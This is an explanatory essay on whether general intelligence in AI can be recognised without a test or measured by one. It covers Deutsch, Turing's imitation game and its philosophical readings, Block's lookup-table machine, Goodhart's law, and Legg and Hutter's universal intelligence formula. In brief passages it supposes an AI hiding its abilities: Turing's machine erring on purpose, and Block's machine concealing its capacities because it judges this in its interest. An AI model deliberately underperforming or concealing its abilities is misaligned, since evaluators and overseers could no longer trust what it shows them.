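# Recognising general intelligence without a test, and whether testing an AI while it is being made does harm

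## The question of recognising general intelligence, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose ability to think, learn or solve problems is as broad as a human's. Researchers disagree about how anyone would know that such a system exists. One answer is a scored test, and another is that people will recognise an AGI without a test when they meet one. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computation, endorsed "Turing's supposition that we'll know an AGI when we see one". The British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed an imitation game in 1950, later called the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text conversation. Deutsch added that being able to recognise an AGI will not help anyone write the program, and that testing an AGI during its creation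 "risks being counterproductive, even immoral", as he thinks testing is in human education.

Deutsch makes three independent claims. The first is that people can recognise an AGI, though he calls this only a "partial ability". The second is that recognising an AGI does not help to build one, just as a passenger may be able to spot a good driver without knowing how to teach driving. The third is that testing an AI while it is being made may do harm, either by being counterproductive or by being immoral. Testing is counterproductive if it makes the resulting system worse, which is an engineering question, and immoral only if there is somebody to wrong. Deutsch did not think there was anybody to wrong in the AI of his day, so in his view giving Siri, Apple's voice assistant, humiliating tasks would harm nobody.

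In the same year, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published nearly the opposite programme in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He dismissed the Turing test because it relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of what they are judging. He wanted a measure precise enough to guide research. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether observers can recognise general intelligence, whether high test scores go with general ability, whether testing harms human learners, and whether using tests during development distorts AI systems. The disagreement became more important in practice in September 2026, when the president of the AI company OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. As the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

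### What "general" adds to "intelligence"

Level of ability and generality are separate dimensions, as Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), and a system can be high on one and low on the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person and can do little else. A five-year-old is much worse at multiplication, but she is more general. She can follow a story, learn a card game in an afternoon and work out where the cat has gone. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023) proposed a grading scheme that rates performance and generality separately.

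Everyday use has blurred the distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean a superhuman intelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. A general system need not be conscious or superhuman, and could have abilities as broad as the five-year-old's without being any cleverer.

The child has few skills so far, but she could acquire a broad range of them. Chollet finds both kinds of breadth, in the skills a system has and in those it could acquire, in the history of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, defined AI in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would take intelligence if humans did them. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. A machine with ten thousand separately programmed skills would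 do well by Minsky's standard but badly by McCarthy's.

Some writers object that people are not general either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues this and points out that Chollet concedes human cognition is general only in a limited sense. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to comparing AI with humans, because "as broad as a human" remains a usable standard even if humans can do only a small part of what minds could do.

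### Families of definition

The term "artificial general intelligence" had more than one meaning almost from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), attributes its first use to Mark Gubrud in 1997. Gubrud applied it to systems that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book's definition was largely about learning rather than replacing people. It required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

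Most later definitions belong to one of four families. The first is based on economic work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The second is based on the range of cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The third is based on efficiency of learning, by which Chollet means how little practice and built-in knowledge a system needs to become skilled at tasks that are new to it. The fourth is based on the creation of explanatory knowledge, Deutsch's term for an understanding of why things are as they are. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create such knowledge.

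These definitions give different results even in ordinary cases. A system might do most office work better than the staff but need millions of recorded examples to learn each new job. It would come close to meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, but by Chollet's measure it would be a poor learner, and Deutsch would ask whether it had ever explained anything.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a real argument: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He grouped definitions by what they count as an achievement and tested the argument against each group. It passed only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those based on graded levels of capability, psychological test batteries or efficiency of learning, and could not be judged under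 economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The differences between the verdicts matter more, because the evidence was the same throughout. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead divides definitions into those that count tasks, look for transfer to new tasks, list capabilities or look for a single unifying mechanism, and finds none of them workable alone.

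The other definitions rely on jobs, abilities or hours of practice, which could in principle be counted. Deutsch holds that an AGI has no fixed criterion for which output should follow which input, so no list of right answers could capture what it does. Anyone who accepts his definition therefore has some reason to share his doubts about tests, a reason the charter's definition doesn't provide.

### Acquaintance, measurement and understanding

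Suppose a family wants to know whether their daughter drives well. Her brother knows by acquaintance, because he has ridden with her for months in rain and heavy traffic and has seen what she does when a lorry pulls out. An examiner who has never met her can find out by measurement, scoring her on a marking sheet over a forty-minute route. If the driver were a computer program, an engineer could also read the code, work out what the car will do at a junction, and so know by understanding how it works.

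Chollet's catalogue of methods for evaluating AI includes a version of each. In human review, judges watch what a system does and score it, as in the Turing test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In white-box analysis, somebody inspects the system's workings and derives its behaviour from them.

Each method has drawbacks. Chollet describes human review as slow, expensive and subjective, while benchmarks are cheap to run and give every system the same questions. White-box analysis can yield the firmest knowledge, sometimes a proof that a program plays perfectly, but it works best where somebody can list or describe every situation the program might face, as in the game Connect Four. Nobody can do that for general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore mechanism and assess only what a system can accomplish,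 so that their method applies to any design.

Deutsch's remark about building rests on the difference between being acquainted with something and understanding it. The brother may be right that his sister can drive, but his judgement doesn't explain what enables her to, so nobody could use it to build something with the same ability.

The two can also conflict. Chollet quotes an old complaint that once people know how a machine does something clever, they stop calling it intelligent. Supporters of AI have often seen this as unfair, with critics changing the standard after every success. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, and his reason concerns what a test score can represent.

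### What a test is for

A final test is a test of a finished system whose result does not shape that system. A driving exam can serve different purposes, but it is usually a final test. The learner takes it at the end of her training, the examiner passes or fails her, and she goes on driving much as she did before.

A driving school could also use the examination to choose between teaching methods. It could teach ten groups in ten ways, send everyone to the examiner, keep the method whose pupils got the best marks, and repeat the process with variations on that method. Even if no pupil ever practised for the examination, after a few years it would have shaped how the school teaches. AI developers do the same when they train several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest benchmark score.

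A test can also supply the training signal. In much of machine learning, the training program adjusts the model after each attempt, in whatever direction raises the score. Driving lessons would work the same way if an examiner sat in the car for every lesson and called out a mark after each manoeuvre, and the learner kept changing what she did until the marks went up.

Choosing between versions and supplying the training signal are both development tests, because both act on a system that is still being made. But a training signal can influence the system much more. When the examiner picks one method out of ten, the choice conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to the school in each round. A pass or fail after every manoeuvre can convey that much in four manoeuvres, and lessons go on for months.

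Deutsch says that AGI researchers will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He also warns against "any testing" during creation, which includes tests used to choose between versions. A final test avoids this objection only while it stays final, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. If a company studies one model's results before it designs the next, the old model's final test has become a development test for the new one. Chollet wants something very like this to happen, but he thinks the field has been following the wrong signal.

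### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If every driving test used the same few quiet streets, a high mark might mostly show that the learner had memorised them. Burnell and colleagues warn of a similar problem in AI called contamination, in which a system's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. They recommend using private tasks that the system cannot have seen before.

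A test's validity depends partly on who or what takes it. Chollet gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn the game, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. Her skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence. A chess program may have reached the same level because programmers built chess into it, in which case its victories show the programmers' intelligence. This is why he thinks the critics were right to stop calling such programs intelligent. Likewise, an examiner can learn much more about a human learner than about a program from forty minutes of driving on a dry day, because the human has spent eighteen years seeing things move and knows that a child may come running after a ball.

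Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems gain by scoring well on it. Suppose a learner driver's mark is the sum of her driving skill and her familiarity with the test route, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. A learner whose mark is ten points above average will then, on average, be five points above average in skill. Choosing the pupils or methods with the best marks therefore still selects for skill, though on average only half of their lead in marks comes from it. Training pupils to raise their marks is riskier. Because a route can be learned in an afternoon and good judgement takes a year, a school that seeks higher marks by the quickest means will teach the route, and its marks will rise without its pupils driving any better.

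Chollet describes the same effect without naming it. He writes that optimising for a single metric tends to produce shortcuts in everything the metric leaves out. His example is Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often so specialised to the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it. How much this weakens a test depends on how easy the shortcut is. If a driving examiner picks a new route every morning, memorising streets no longer helps, and learning to drive may become the easiest way to pass.

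## The view that we will know general intelligence when we see it

The judge in Turing's imitation game should be even harder to prepare for than a driving examiner who picks a new route every morning, because she can ask about almost anything and has no marking sheet for a learner to study. Turing's writings support part of the supposition that Deutsch attributes to him, but they also contain a reason to doubt it.

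### What Turing supposed

Turing described three versions of the game, in 1948, 1950 and 1952. The earliest comes at the end of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote there that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might think a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out the rules of its behaviour, would not. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot bases her interpretation of Turing on this passage in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020).

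Turing illustrated this with chess. A rather poor player receives moves from another room, where either a second poor player chooses them or a man works them out by following a chess program with pencil and paper. Turing said that the player may find it hard to tell which opponent he has, and reported having done an experiment of roughly this kind. He said that playing against such a "paper machine" gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits "against something alive". Anyone who thinks this feeling is mistaken when the opponent is a procedure that one person can carry out on paper has some reason to distrust it in other cases.

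*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) set out the version that became famous. It starts from a game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another has to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, so the choice is between a machine and a man. The standard is how often a human deceiver succeeds, so there is no fixed pass mark. If interrogators misidentified the man and the woman in forty games out of a hundred, the machine would have to cause about forty mistakes too.

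Typing keeps appearance and voice out of the contest. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can cover almost any field of human activity, and his samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The imagined witness takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game well would make mistakes on purpose.

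In the 1950 paper, Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time, so he was predicting a machine that people could still often detect. On BBC radio in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman, his colleague at Manchester, asked about a contest with "no questions barred", and Turing said a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand any chance. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the beginning of this century. His two forecasts are compatible, however, because fooling three people in ten for five minutes is much easier than fooling people who can ask unlimited questions.

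The sentence closest to Deutsch's supposition comes straight after Turing's 1950 forecast. Turing expected that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Deutsch quoted this line in *Creative Blocks* (abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School, 2012) as a failed prediction of when AGI would arrive, and he may well have had it in mind again in 2019. But Turing was predicting how people would talk. He had opened the same paper by calling it absurd to use an opinion poll to settle whether machines can think, so he presumably did not think that general agreement would prove anything.

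None of the three texts says that people will know a thinking machine when they see one. Turing made a more modest remark about how people recognise thought in each other. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, nobody could know that anyone else thinks. He said people avoid arguing about this endlessly by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This convention is a way of treating people, and somebody could follow it without being able to detect thought.

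Turing's answer to Jefferson does go on to describe something like detection. An oral examiner can find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined such an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, which compared someone to a summer's day. The machine explains that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson could dismiss a machine that kept answering like this. This is close in substance, though not in wording, to the view Deutsch attributes to him, that an intelligent questioner can find out whether a machine is intelligent by talking to it.

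In the broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (archived under Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), Turing declined to define thinking and saw no need for people to agree on a definition. He also changed his imitation game so that a jury would judge many times, sometimes with a real person answering, and the machine would have to fool a considerable proportion of the jurors. Like Deutsch, Turing believed that people could judge without a definition. But he hid the candidate, let the judges face humans as well and proposed to count their mistakes, and a person who simply meets an AGI has none of these safeguards.

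### Three readings of the game

Philosophers disagree about what a machine would show by winning the game. Most have taken the game as a definition of thinking, or at least of intelligence. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gave this idea its most careful form before attacking it. In that form, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. If that is right, a machine with this capacity is intelligent by definition, just as an unmarried man is a bachelor, and there is nothing more to discover about whether it is intelligent.

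Turing's remarks fit this reading poorly. He declined to give a definition, and he granted in 1950 that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Such a machine would lose the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if some machine could play satisfactorily. He was therefore offering winning as at most a sufficient condition for thinking, since a machine that loses may also think.

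James Moor, another philosopher, read the game as a source of evidence. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes, he wrote that a machine's success in a rigorous test would give "good inductive grounds" for believing that it thinks. Moor's reason for believing that other people think was that this belief is part of his best theory of why they act as they do, and he saw no reason why he could not come to know that a computer thinks in the same way. The evidence is weaker the more easily an unthinking machine could win. If nine in ten thinking machines would win but only one in a hundred unthinking ones, a win multiplies the odds that a machine thinks by 90. If half of the unthinking machines would also win, a win multiplies those odds by only 1.8.

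Proudfoot rejects the reading that Turing took thinking to be an inner process and the game to be a way of detecting it. She points out that Turing agreed with Newman, in the 1952 discussion, that judges may not "go behind the scenes" to criticise a machine's method. That doesn't seem to rule out the reading, since a wine taster may not look at the label but is still trying to work out what is in the bottle. Proudfoot's other evidence is stronger. Turing told the same audience that once people can see cause and effect "working themselves out in the brain", they stop regarding the process as thinking and see "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". This is an odd thing to say if he believed that thinking was an inner process the game could detect.

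Proudfoot proposes that intelligence, for Turing, depends partly on observers' responses, as many philosophers think colour does. On such a theory, to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. Her version of Turing's criterion is that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no restriction on topics. Her reading explains features of the game that puzzle other readers. A series of problems would be enough to measure a machine's behaviour, without a human rival, a deception or a count of the interrogator's errors. Her reading also fits Turing's 1948 remark about the observer's state of mind.

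Block had already asked whether a machine's thinking could depend on "how gullible human interrogators tend to be". His example was the program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so if a user mentioned "father", it might ask to hear more about the user's father. It also turned users' sentences into questions, changing "you" to "I". The program had no intelligence, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

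A defender of Proudfoot can answer that the secretary was not judging in normal conditions, because she had no human to compare with the program and no particular reason to be suspicious. A white wall, similarly, does not become red under a red lamp. But the "average" interrogator is still a problem, because people who have used chatbots for years know what to look for. If the average interrogator of 1970 took a program for a person and the average interrogator of today would not, a defender of this type of theory has to specify which of them counts, since otherwise the program could stop thinking without changing.

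Some readers think that philosophers have taken Turing's imitation game too seriously. In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy thought Turing meant the paper more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy. But Proudfoot points out that Turing called the game a "criterion" and repeatedly a "test". He could have enjoyed writing the paper and still have meant it seriously.

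Deutsch's supposition fits best with Moor's reading. If the game defined thinking, an observer would have nothing to recognise beyond the performance. If thinking depended on observers' responses, average observers in the right conditions could not be wrong about a machine that seemed intelligent to them. But Deutsch calls recognition only a "partial ability", and he wants to recognise a process inside the system, the creation of explanatory knowledge, which either happens or does not.

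### Deutsch's standard of explanation

In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch argued that a person, human or artificial, is something that can create new explanations, and that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He gave little weight to behaviour that merely suggests a mind. Many people take some apes' ability to learn facts about themselves from a mirror as a sign of self-awareness, but Deutsch replied that programmers could easily write software to do the same. He also cited Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which found that apes can pick up useful behaviours from one another without understanding what they are for. In the Oxford Martin School version of the essay, he concludes from this that apes do not have general intelligence.

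An explanation of how a system works matters more to David Deutsch than an impressive performance. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he criticised the Turing test for requiring a judge to decide without any explanation of how the candidate works. In his view, the judge needs to know who created the knowledge in the candidate's answers, because if the designers did, the program is not intelligent, however good the answers are.

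The 2019 essay suggests how demanding an explanation can be consistent with saying that people will know an AGI when they see one. According to Deutsch, people understand each other's actions and words by guessing what the other person is trying to achieve and correcting the guess when it fails. For example, an observer who sees someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling works out that he wants to make a fire. Recognising a person is then a kind of explaining. The observer guesses that the other is thinking, looks for a better explanation of what he does, and keeps the guess if she cannot find one.

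This also helps to explain Deutsch's complaint that the Turing test "requires a thinking judge". A judge who has to invent and criticise explanations must have the ability she is looking for, so no mechanical scoring rule could replace her. Her hesitation can't serve as a score either. Deutsch imagines a huge online project in which a program practises on human judges until it becomes an AGI. The plan depends on the assumption that the longer a judge remains unsure whether the program is a person, the closer it is to being one, and he sees no reason to expect that. A slightly better impostor may keep her guessing for longer without getting any closer to thinking.

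Failure in front of a judge would not prove that a machine lacks general intelligence either. Deutsch writes that an AGI could learn to win at chess, but could also decide in mid-game to play the most interesting moves instead of the winning ones, or refuse to play. Similarly, Block argues that a machine might have all the capacities a judge is looking for and hide them because it believes that acting intelligently is not in its interest.

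Turing and Deutsch disagree most clearly about what happens when somebody finds out how a machine works. Turing observed that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent. If that were always true, knowing how an AGI works, which Deutsch considers the best evidence of its intelligence, would make it seem unintelligent, and an engineer who fully understood it would be the person least likely to recognise it. Deutsch avoids this problem by separating explaining from predicting. He holds that, without running an AGI, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. An engineer might therefore understand that the program makes progress by guessing and criticising, but be no more able to predict its next idea than a colleague's. Whether most people would still call such a program intelligent is a question about psychology,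 and Turing may have been right that they would not.

The view is also hard to apply in practice, because the kind of explanation Deutsch wants requires a theory of how thinking works, and he believes that nobody yet has one detailed enough to program. Until someone does, an observer can use explanations mainly to rule candidates out, as Byrne's work did for gorillas. She can say that a system's designers supplied its answers, but she cannot check its workings against a description of what a thinker should contain.

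### The GPT-8 condition

According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later asked Deutsch about a hypothetical future model, GPT-8. The model solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

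His reasons concerned the choice of problem more than the physics. He said that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, whereas a program turns prompts into output. On this view, a system that solved quantum gravity because a user typed in the problem would have left out the most important part, which is choosing to work on it. Einstein worked on gravity because he had noticed that something in existing physics did not make sense to him, not because anyone had set him the question.

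Altman's condition is a test in the ordinary sense, because it specifies in advance what a system would have to do and what people should conclude if it did. It would also be a final test, applied to a finished model. But it differs from a benchmark in ways that matter to Deutsch. Nobody has an answer key for quantum gravity, so physicists would have to judge the new theory by criticising it and looking for experiments that could refute it. Nobody could write a scoring rule for the story of how the model found the theory, either. The judge would have to decide whether the story explains the discovery better than the alternatives, such as the developers having steered the model towards the problem.

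Deutsch's requirement that the system choose its own problem is awkward to test. An examiner who tells the model to solve quantum gravity has made the choice for it, and if she tells it to choose a problem, she has still set it a task. Deutsch saw the same paradox in an imaginary school subject called Disobedience, with compulsory lessons and an end-of-term exam. His condition works best if nobody sets it and somebody later notices that a system has met it. Once a company adopts it as a target, Goodhart's law applies. A correct theory of quantum gravity would be much harder to fake than the story of how the model came to work on it. Developers could train a model to produce moving accounts of its curiosity, and those accounts would then be little evidence of where the problem came from.

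As a requirement, the condition would also be far too strict. Physicists have not solved quantum gravity, and most people could not follow the solution. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) answered sceptics who ask whether a computer can do what Einstein did by pointing out that almost no human can either. Altman's condition can at best identify one exceptional case. It does not help us recognise a machine that is as general as an ordinary adult but does not specialise in physics.

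### Block's machine that looks up every answer

Block set out to show that something could converse perfectly and have no intelligence. He imagines a large and clever team listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. The team might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After each later remark from the judge, it picks a conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the next sentence.

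The machine has a sensible answer to whatever the judge types. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says. If it makes a clever pun, one of them may remember which colleague came up with it. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He denies that this is prejudice in favour of human brains, since he accepts that Martians with quite different mental processes could be intelligent. He rules out one particular process, which is looking up answers that somebody else has already worked out.

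An obvious objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block replies with the example of a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays Black against one and White against the other, and passes each grandmaster's moves to the other. Anyone who learned of the trick would stop admiring his chess, without thinking they had changed the meaning of a word. People already revise their ordinary judgements of intelligence when they discover that a performance came from somewhere else.

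Block's figures can help us judge whether such a machine could exist. He assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word English sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. At the same pace, the five minutes of Turing's forecast would contain about eight sentences, four from each side, giving (10¹⁵)⁸, or 10¹²⁰, possible conversations. Even this smaller number far exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

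Block describes a smaller design in which the conversations form a branching tree. The programmers write one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's sentences multiply the possibilities. A five-minute conversation then requires about (10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰ replies. If each reply took up one atom, the machine would need the atoms of about a thousand Suns. If the judge had only a million possible remarks at each turn, the number of replies would fall to 10²⁴, and eight billion people each writing one every second would finish in about four million years. The restricted table would also fail as soon as the judge said something not on the list.

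Given these numbers, a pure table cannot explain any real machine's success. For somebody who takes the game as evidence, a possibility that can never occur does not weaken that evidence. Proudfoot includes the words "in the actual world" in her version of Turing's criterion for the same reason. She also notes that Turing regarded the time a machine takes as the real technical difficulty. In IEEE Spectrum she cites a remark from the 1952 broadcast that brute-force search might take "thousands of millions of years". Newman was talking about working out every possible game of chess, but conversation has far more possibilities.

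Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, so the game fails as a definition of intelligence however large the table would have to be. If intelligence simply meant the capacity to converse sensibly, then even a physically impossible machine with that capacity would count as intelligent, and it plainly would not. Some defenders amend the definition to require that the machine avoid an explosive search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because they are now judging the machine partly by its inner workings.

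Because the full table is impossible to build, any real machine that converses well must use something more compact, but this does not show that it must think. Block himself suggests one candidate, a limited set of stored conversations combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would not need to be perfect, because people in a long test also misread questions, lose interest and ramble. How far such shortcuts can go is an engineering question that arithmetic about the full table cannot answer.

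Deutsch can accept nearly all of this. By his standard, the programmers created the knowledge in Aunt Bertha's answers, so the machine is not intelligent. But he must then admit that a person who only talked to it would wrongly judge it intelligent. Unless knowing an AGI when we see it includes being able to find out something about how it came to give its answers, the ability is seriously incomplete.

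Deutsch and Block disagree about a different machine. Block describes a computer that predicts what a particular person would type by calculating the movements of every elementary particle in her body. He thinks it would not be intelligent, because it would be calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy, or whatever she does. Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible because a computer can, in principle, emulate anything physical, including a brain, in as much detail as one likes. On that view, the calculation would contain a thinker. Two people could know everything about how this machine works and still disagree about whether it thinks, which is a problem for the idea that an explanation will settle the question.

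### Does the game detect intelligence or a human upbringing?

Block's machine would win the game without being intelligent, but the cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that an intelligent machine would lose. A judge could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how well a pen would serve as a weapon. People's answers to such questions show a pattern because they have grown up with human bodies in a particular culture and have absorbed many associations without noticing. A machine with a different history would give different answers, however well it could reason. French concluded that the game tests for a culturally specific kind of human intelligence.

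He compared it to a test for flight on an island where the only flying things are seagulls. The islanders decide that something can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so an aeroplane would fail their test.

Turing's remark about thinking "very different from what a man does" shows that he had anticipated the general worry, and his answer covers much of French's case. If the game is only a sufficient condition, the theory isn't harmed when aeroplanes fail the seagull test. But the game is less useful, because a test that only near-perfect imitations of people can pass might miss the first AGI. Forbidding questions about cereal names would not obviously help. French doubted that anyone could separate questions that draw on unconscious associations from questions that don't, since even a conversation about a poem involves both kinds.

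French also assumed that a machine would need something close to a human life to acquire human associations. That assumption looks less secure now, because language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which contains traces of people's associations. A model might learn from text alone how a silly brand name sounds to an English speaker. Machines could then answer French's questions well, but a good answer would not show much about intelligence, so his argument would still count against using the game as a measure, though for a different reason.

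Deutsch's version of recognition avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on whether a machine resembles a human being. A mind that lacked human tastes but produced good new explanations would qualify. Human observers might still overlook it, because they recognise explanations best when these concern problems they already care about, and a machine could be working on different ones.

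### Other minds

Even a judge who knew everything a machine had ever said or done could not observe its experience. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and it applies to people too. Harnad argues that it has no solution for machines because it has none for humans. All the possible evidence about another body fits equally well with its having a mind and with its merely behaving as if it did. Physicists cannot observe quarks directly either, but without quarks their theories fail to predict what happens. Harnad says that a theory of behaviour, by contrast, works just as well without a mind in it.

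Much like Turing, Harnad concludes that people should give a machine that behaves as they do the same benefit of the doubt they give each other, since they already rely on an informal version of the test with one another. But he thinks a typed conversation is too narrow a sample of behaviour. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that can do everything people do among objects and other people, such as recognising a cup and picking it up as well as discussing it. Words in a dictionary lead only to other words, and he doubts that a system could talk sensibly about the world for long without some direct contact with it. He admits that even this test cannot guarantee that the robot has a mind.

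The appeal to consistency is less decisive than it sounds, because people don't judge each other on behaviour alone. They also know that other people have similar brains and came into being in the same way. Somebody who knows that her own brain produces experience has at least a weak reason to think that her neighbour's does too, but no such reason to think that a computer has experience. She may still follow the polite convention and treat the computer as a thinker, but she has less justification for doing so than she has with her neighbour.

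How much this matters to Deutsch depends on what he wants to recognise. Harnad uses "having a mind", "understanding" and "intelligence" interchangeably, for something that only its owner can verify. Deutsch defines thinking by what it creates, and anyone can examine a new explanation. Physicists could study GPT-8's theory of quantum gravity, find the step that nobody had taken before and ask where it came from. If it did not come from the designers or the training data, the hypothesis that the system created it would explain something. Thinking in Deutsch's sense can therefore help a theory explain things, which Harnad says a mind cannot do. Deutsch does not claim that this settles everything, since he believes that the nature of subjective sensation is "intimately connected" with the problem of AGI. An observer might therefore have good reason to say that a machine thinks but still be unsure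 whether it feels anything.

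## The view that general intelligence can be measured

A judge who talks to a machine may be right about its intelligence, but a second judge may disagree, and neither can easily show the other where the mistake is. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes contests based on the imitation game in which judges mistook plainly unintelligent programs for people, and one in which they mistook a person for a program. One judge thought the person was a program because no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Unless the judges had agreed beforehand on a limit to what a person could know about Shakespeare, nobody could apply the same standard to the next candidate or argue that the limit was too low.

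If a tester publishes the tasks, the marking rule and the conditions, a critic can repeat the test, report a different result, or point to an unfair question. Chollet prefers benchmarks to judges partly for this reason.

A procedure can give consistent results without being a valid measure of intelligence, as a bathroom scale does. But in human testing, useful measurement came before agreement on what the tests measured. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins, and the results predicted how well children did at school. Legg and Hutter note that some experts still doubt whether modern IQ tests capture all of intelligence, although the scores are stable and predict academic performance well.

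### Universal intelligence

IQ compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that could include a fly, a chatbot and a chess computer. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

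The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the agent's next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two fifty-cent coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if it is right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

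E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length is measured on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. An irregular string of the same length almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The environment's weight in the total is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

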